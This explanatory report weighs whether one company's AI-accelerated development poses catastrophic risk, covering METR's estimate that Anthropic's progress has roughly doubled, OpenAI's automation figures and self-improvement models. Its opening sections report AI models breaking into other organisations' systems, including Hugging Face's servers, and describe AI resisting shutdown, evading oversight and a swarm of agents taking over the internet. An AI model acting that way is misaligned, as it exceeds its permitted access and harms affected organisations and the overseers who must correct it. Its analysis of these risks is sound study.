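# Does Rapid AI Development by a Single Company Pose a Catastrophic Risk? The Arguments and the Evidence

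## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Artificial intelligence companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Some researchers, officials and company leaders think this could let one company improve its systems so fast that it causes harm on a global scale: a pandemic that someone designed with a model's help, software that its makers can no longer switch off, or one firm with power over everybody else. Others think the danger is remote, or suspect that the warnings mostly serve the companies that issue them. The claim has several parts, and people who appear to disagree about the whole claim often disagree about only one part.

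The claim concerns frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such a company gathers text, code and other data, trains a model on many thousands of specialised chips, tests it, and then sells access to it or uses it in-house. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names four: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI. Meta and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, also train large models.

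People worried about where AI might lead before today's AI companies existed. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people in 2023, that called for making the prevention of human extinction by AI a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

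The dispute revived in September 2026, as Veiga's Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had got past other organisations' security, in OpenAI's case by breaking into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed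 that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to a later version of the story, ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but allowed that some regulation was necessary. Veiga writes that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are.

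### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of working government, with human extinction as the extreme case. Existential risk is narrower and covers only extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Coxon's 10% and the 25% that Amodei gave in September 2025 are not directly comparable. Coxon's figure is for extinction, while Amodei's is for a much wider class of outcomes, including severe job disruption, dangerous misuse and loss of human control, according to The Washington Times (2026).

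Researchers often measure capability with a capability index, a single score per model that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). The research group Epoch AI publishes an index called the ECI, and Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own versions. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

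AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which a developer's progress is faster than in an earlier reference period, regardless of how much of the speedup AI caused. Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a task with AI than without it. A large uplift on one task need not produce a large acceleration overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, pointed out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

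Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Anthropic uses the phrase more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". The two senses cause a lot of confusion because AI already does some, but not all, of the work of building AI. Writers who mean the strict sense sometimes say "full" recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps getting faster without added human effort. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models of automated AI research predict that many years of progress at the current rate would happen in months. Most of this would happen through internal deployment, a company's use of its own models in its own work,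 often before or without public release.

Misalignment is a system's tendency to pursue something other than what its developers intend, and it does not require malice. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* gives the example of a system that tries to prevent people from switching it off because a shutdown would interfere with its assigned goal. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. An agent that "goes rogue", as journalists put it, has gone beyond its assigned task. If its operators notice and shut it down, the incident may be grave, but they have not lost control in this sense.

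### Speed, singleness and severity

The claim combines three ideas: that capability grows fast, that the danger comes from one company, and that the harm is global. Any of them can be true without the others.

The claim combines rapid development, a single company and catastrophic harm, and each can occur without the other two. Every leading developer could double its pace in the same year and produce nothing more than better accounting software. One firm could hold a ten-year lead in machine translation while improving its product slowly and posing no danger. A dozen companies could also advance side by side at an unhurried pace until any of their models could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, which might kill millions.

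"Single company" is also ambiguous. It may mean that one company is so far ahead that nobody else can match or check its systems, or that one company among several is careless, whether or not it leads. Amodei's account of the danger fits the second meaning better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that in a world where many actors can build powerful AI, the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards that each system's developers put in place, and the chance of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) similarly proposed assessing loss-of-control risk for each company as a whole and then combining the results into a picture of the industry.

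A single company's lead may be short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Anthropic, cites Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, the claim that one dominant company poses a catastrophic risk requires an explanation of why a lead of a few months would be enough. No such explanation is needed if the risk comes from one company's carelessness.

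Much of the harm on record is serious but local. In 2025, as Veiga recounts, Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital could kill people without threatening anyone in the next city. Amodei's swarm falls somewhere between local and catastrophic harm. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be enormous, but it would be catastrophic in the sense above only if the swarm also killed people on a mass scale or brought down working governments. Evidence of local harm makes worse harm more plausible, but inferring one from the other requires a separate argument.

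### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for the claim goes like this:

1. One company's development of AI is speeding up, partly because of its own AI.
2. The speed-up could strengthen itself.
3. Rivals, regulators and safeguards would not keep up.
4. The resulting systems could cause global harm, through loss of control, misuse or concentrated power.
5. The company's speed makes that harm likelier than it would otherwise be.

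Therefore rapid development by a single company poses a catastrophic risk.

Premise 1 is the easiest to measure. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the gain to AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The cause matters as much as the pace, because a speedup that came only from more chips or staff would not support premise 2.

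In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the feedback loop behind premise 2. A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next, stronger model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. But a speed-up may also happen only once. A company that doubles its rate of progress and then stays at that rate satisfies premise 1 but not premise 2.

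Premise 3 covers rivals, regulators and safeguards, which affect risk in different ways. Rivals who keep up prevent one company from dominating the rest, but they do nothing to make its models safe and may well push it to hurry. Regulators and safeguards affect safety directly. Amodei worries chiefly about safeguards and wants capability to grow slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Veiga adds that governments and evaluators are struggling with the pace and that some countries' new AI laws conflict with one another. A reader could therefore accept that safeguards are falling behind while doubting that any one company will outpace its rivals.

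Premise 4 includes three routes to harm, and a person may believe in one but not another. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Yet he told the broadcaster TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to mediate what people read and hear. The routes also depend on the other premises to different degrees. Misuse hardly depends on premise 2, since steady progress could produce a model good enough to help a terrorist build a weapon.

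Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but without it the argument has nothing to do with speed. The premise is that global harm is more likely if the company keeps up its present pace than if it went at an ordinary pace while everyone else carried on as before. Its importance depends on how much more likely the harm is at the present pace.

Some of the gravest warnings don't depend on this premise. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods and current understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". That warning would apply equally to a company that built it slowly with the same methods. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei would have the driver slow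 from 90 km/h to about 85 (Häggström earlier wrote 50, which he now thinks too generous), when the only safe course is to stop. In this analogy, slowing down mostly delays the fall. Amodei's proposal does depend on premise 5, because slowing down helps only if people can use the extra months to learn where the danger lies.

### Possible, likely and imminent

Premises 2 and 4 contain the word "could", so the argument can establish at most that such a catastrophe is possible. That claim is weak and therefore hard to refute. It requires premises 2 and 4 as written, some difference in risk under premise 5, however small, and circumstances in which premises 1 and 3 might come true. It does not require evidence that any company is speeding up today.

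The claim that a catastrophe is "likely" requires much more. If "likely" means more probable than not over some stated period, then "could" in premises 2 and 4 has to become "probably would", and the first four premises all have to hold together. Someone who gives each of those premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at about 41% for all four, which is less than even. (This calculation applies to the route through self-improvement; misuse can lead to catastrophe without one of the four.) The size of the difference in premise 5 also matters, because if a catastrophe were likely at any pace, that likelihood would be little evidence about the effect of one company's speed. By this standard, Coxon's estimate of 10% means that a catastrophe is possible but not likely. That risk is still not negligible, and Axios observes that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane,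 a drug or a nuclear reactor.

For the risk to be imminent, premise 1 must already be true, premise 2 must describe something under way or about to start, premise 3 must hold for today's regulators and safeguards, and premise 4 must be true of present systems or the next few. Even if premise 2 is soon true, premise 4 may not be. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. His forecast is about self-improvement. On harm, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not bring about a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the skills in which AI would first have to improve a great deal: planning on its own over long periods,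 hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Even one company's statements can mix the present with the near future. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a safety document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the safety document concerned a single model and the filing concerned where the company's research was heading.

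### Three general objections

Some critics raise objections that are not aimed at any single premise. The first is that capability turns into harm slowly because of physical and institutional obstacles. In Newsbeast's *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward points out that the internet is not one system and that traffic can flow around a blockage. The second is that the probabilities people quote mean little because, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues in the same Greek article, nobody can currently confirm or refute the scenarios behind them. The third is that the warnings lead to regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern, for instance by keeping out smaller competitors. This last objection concerns motives and remedies, and it could be entirely correct even if all five premises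 were true.

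## Whether AI is speeding up development inside one company

The first premise is that one company's development of AI is speeding up, and that its own AI is part of the reason. The best evidence on both points comes from Anthropic, where METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with internal data before estimating that the pace had doubled. OpenAI has published more modest figures about itself. Readers need to know what both sets of figures measure to judge them, and the most important figures come from a capability index.

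### What a "rate of progress" is

A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years. At first nearly every model fails it, and a few years later nearly every model passes. An index gets round this by linking many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and it predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

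score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program fits the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses to all the known scores at once. Because some models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so it makes no sense to call a model that scores 160 twice as capable as one that scores 80. Yearly gains, however, can be compared this way. The rate of progress is the slope, in points per year, of a line fitted to the scores plotted against the models' dates. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives an invented example of an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, which means its rate has doubled.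 That does not mean that the next model will arrive in half the time, or that each research team works twice as fast.

The method is less reliable when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score close to 100%. At 97%, for example, a few faulty questions can shift a model's estimated ability a good deal, because the curve is nearly flat there. Comparing an early slope with a late one also assumes that a point gained among the strongest models represents as much improvement as a point gained among weaker ones, but the formula guarantees this only on its own scale.

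Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the AECI, includes scores for models that the company has not released.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers, and included about fifteen interviews. METR's own list of the data it saw, in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), headcount, spending on AI agents, and records crediting past improvements to particular staff. Anthropic turned down a few requests.

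METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval allows for scatter in the data under one chosen method. METR also tried other methods, and Bot Mutiny reports that the results ran from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly three years' progress in one. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team did not entirely agree. Every estimate in the range is above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration on the index is fairly good, but the evidence for any particular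 size of acceleration is much weaker.

The answer depends a good deal on models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic earlier gave a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR calls three of these Models 2, 3 and 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Judging from public models alone, as thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at its old pace. Scores from the unreleased models favour a sustained faster pace, but they cover only a few months.

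The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration and make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 misleading. The published evidence does not settle which is right. At 1.4, Anthropic would need almost a year and five months at its old pace to match what it now does in a year. At 1.9, it would need nearly two years.

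### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's training compute began to grow faster. Models trained with more compute are generally better, so their scores would probably have risen faster too. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility about Mythos Preview, an early version of the Mythos model. If it was simply a bigger model, the jump might be temporary, and later models might return to a slower pace. The newsletter could not find reliable compute estimates to check this. METR had the company's own figures and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Being able to check this explanation is perhaps the clearest benefit of giving outsiders access to the company's data.

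The rest may have causes other than AI. A company can hire better researchers, collect better data, reorganise its teams or hit on a good idea in the same months that its staff start to use stronger models. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that this is substantially uncertain.

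The guess has a consequence that is easy to work out. An acceleration of 1.9 means that 0.9 has been added to the old pace of 1. If AI accounts for 80% of the addition, it contributes 0.72 and everything else contributes 0.18. Without AI's added help Anthropic would therefore be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The same sum for METR's other estimates, with AI's share kept at 80%, gives these results:

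| Estimated acceleration | Pace without AI's added help | Factor by which AI multiplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 (lower end of the interval) | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 1.36 | 2.06 |

If AI's share were only just over half, the central estimate would give a pace of about 1.45 without AI, and AI would multiply that by only 1.3. So METR's headline figure is compatible with a fairly modest contribution from AI. However, Anthropic's staff already used AI during the earlier period, so 1.18 is the pace of a company whose AI help stayed at its old level. A company with no AI would presumably be slower.

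Anthropic's employees give far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, those who used the strongest internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae reports that people answered with little effort and that individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

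METR had already made similar complaints in May 2026, when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research finding that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold productivity gain would literally mean. Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but each did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author thought a gain this large very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain is a much stronger claim.

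The employees' answers may still be right about part of their work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes half of a researcher's 40-hour week go 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half. The first 20 hours shrink to 1 hour and 40 minutes, so the whole week's work takes 21 hours and 40 minutes, which is about 1.85 times as fast. Someone who has just watched a day's coding finish in 40 minutes may well answer "12", which is correct for the coding alone. The company as a whole may gain less than the researcher does, since experiments also have to wait for chips.

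METR's interviews are consistent with this. Researchers said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though they described "signs of life". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

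Anthropic has published other measures, but they are even harder to convert into a pace of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, the company calls its eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. That is an enormous improvement, but on a narrow task with a clear score, the kind where one would expect AI to do best.

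Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of that work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Some forecasters have extrapolated this trend to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. But Claude's share of the work can rise without speeding up development. If the quarter of the work that Claude leads was never causing delays, the company won't finish its next model any sooner.

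METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident in this assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in. For the first premise, the finding means only that METR saw no sign that the present pace is about to end. Whether progress might feed on itself is a question for economic models as much as for evidence from inside a company.

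### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has not let an outside group make a comparable estimate, so the evidence comes from the company itself. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, claims that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The average number of experiments among researchers who ran them was the highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown.

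The same document reports that agents still needed steering. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

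A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November and focused on how often agents succeed without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But staff chose which tasks to give the agents. If they learned over the summer which tasks agents handle well, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain part of the rise.

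Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. They completed 29% of tasks to build the environments in which models train and take tests, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These differences matter more than the average because a new model needs every step to work. A company whose agents monitor training runs well but often fail to build the training environments will still have to wait for people to build them.

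Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) says that OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are weak evidence because they come from a few people judging their own contributions, but they agree with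 what METR heard at Anthropic, which is that AI mostly helps to carry out people's ideas.

One of OpenAI's surveys can be roughly compared with the 12 at Anthropic. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. iXBT reports that the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. The question is hypothetical, and a team would presumably cut its least useful members first, which would make 1.67 too high. Still, asking people what they would give up seems to produce much more modest estimates than asking how much faster they feel.

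OpenAI's internal version of the ECI is the measure closest to METR's. iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on this index since August 2025. That is about 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024.

### Why the two companies' figures differ

The 1.9 and 1.17 don't show that Anthropic's AI does far more for it than OpenAI's does, because the two figures use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with Anthropic's own earlier pace. The 1.17 is OpenAI's recent pace divided by Epoch's estimate for the whole frontier, which covers a period that overlaps with OpenAI's. If OpenAI and others had sped up during 2026, Epoch's estimate of 14 would already include some of the speed-up, and the ratio would understate it.

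A company's measured acceleration also depends on how fast it was improving before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic went from 9 points a year to 17, while OpenAI went from 14 to 16. Anthropic's acceleration would be 1.9 and OpenAI's 1.14, yet the two would now be improving at almost the same speed. A company that catches up with its rivals in this way will look as if it is accelerating, whatever its AI contributes. METR lists unusually slow growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

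Each company also runs its own version of the index, with its own choice of tests and its own unreleased models. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's independent ones. This is hard to reconcile with METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes its models less than others do. The two are unlikely to both be the main explanation, and outsiders have no good way to choose between them.

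OpenAI's restrictions after the Hugging Face attack probably explain little. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A two-week pause in a period of more than a year would not reduce a doubling to a rise of a sixth. In August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2% in a week. But OpenAI says that researchers used the chips for other work, and that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

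Anthropic may still really be speeding up more than OpenAI. Its researchers may have stronger internal models, or make better use of them. Nobody has published the comparison needed to find out, which would measure each company against its own past, using the same tests for both.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Both companies' scores have a limitation that more access would not remove. Benchmark answers have to be gradable, so an index mostly tracks work with a clear right answer. Developers also train their models on such tasks, because a program can reward correct results automatically. Scores may therefore rise faster than a model's usefulness on vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. METR gives this as a reason its estimate may be too high. Saturation adds noise in either direction. The estimate may also be too low, for instance if Anthropic has since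 automated more of its research and sped up further.

The redactions also make METR's report hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the algorithms have improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not show the evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might reasonably reach a different conclusion. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 is public, but readers have to take the 80% figure, which the causal half of the premise depends on, largely on trust.

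METR is reasonably but not perfectly independent. It took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. However, thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

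McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument has some force. If a particular way of using agents had doubled a company's pace, publishing it would help every rival. The argument is weaker for a forecast or a summary statistic, from which a rival would learn that Anthropic is going fast but not how.

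Critics reply that the public has been asked to accept an important conclusion it cannot examine. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls this a verdict without the evidence. The Indian Express reports a broader charge that Anthropic contradicts itself by campaigning for safety while accelerating the technology. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether METR's estimate is right. thezvi wanted fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full evidence in confidence, which would address most of McCandlish's concern about rivals.

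An earlier episode shows why the difference between public and private evidence matters. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from automated research as low. It was less confident in that rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

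Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace of progress as an early warning that automated research may become dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the larger assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted by KSL). In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

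The disagreement is partly about the baseline. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's statement in August compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR's 1.9 compares the company's pace with that of an earlier period. By the calculation above, AI's added help accounts for a factor of about 1.6. That excludes whatever AI already contributed in the earlier period, for which nobody has published a figure, so the total could be above or below 2. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold but judged that its newest released model had not, which leaves the same doubt. McCandlish promised another report from the company with its own analysis of its speed and whether it meets the threshold.

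OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. Its own measures fall into three groups: inputs such as spending on agents, activity such as code and experiments, and results such as index scores. Inputs and activity are easy to count but can grow enormously while progress barely changes. Index scores measure progress more directly but give little indication of its cause. Outsiders could compare the figures reported under such a rule only if developers agreed on the tests, the starting period and the treatment of unreleased models before seeing the results.

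## Whether the speed-up could feed on itself

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before does not settle the second premise, that the speed-up could strengthen itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

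Observers disagree about what AI companies' heavy use of AI implies. According to a workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some take it as a sign that full automation of AI research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### The gap in Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

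That doesn't follow from those steps alone. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet even the thousandth is only about 21% better than the first. The gains might also stay the same size but take longer and longer to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that AI could do all of AI research without setting off an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Good's argument leaves open whether AI systems' ability to find improvements would grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

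### A model with one number

Forethought, a research organisation, has used a simple model of this contest. In the model, AI does all of a company's research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. "Software" means everything that determines how much AI work the company gets out of those chips, so doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. The variable r is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

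At r = 1.2, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the doubling before it. But the company now has twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer. Here are the results for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, when the first takes six months:

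| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 28.5 months | 148 months |

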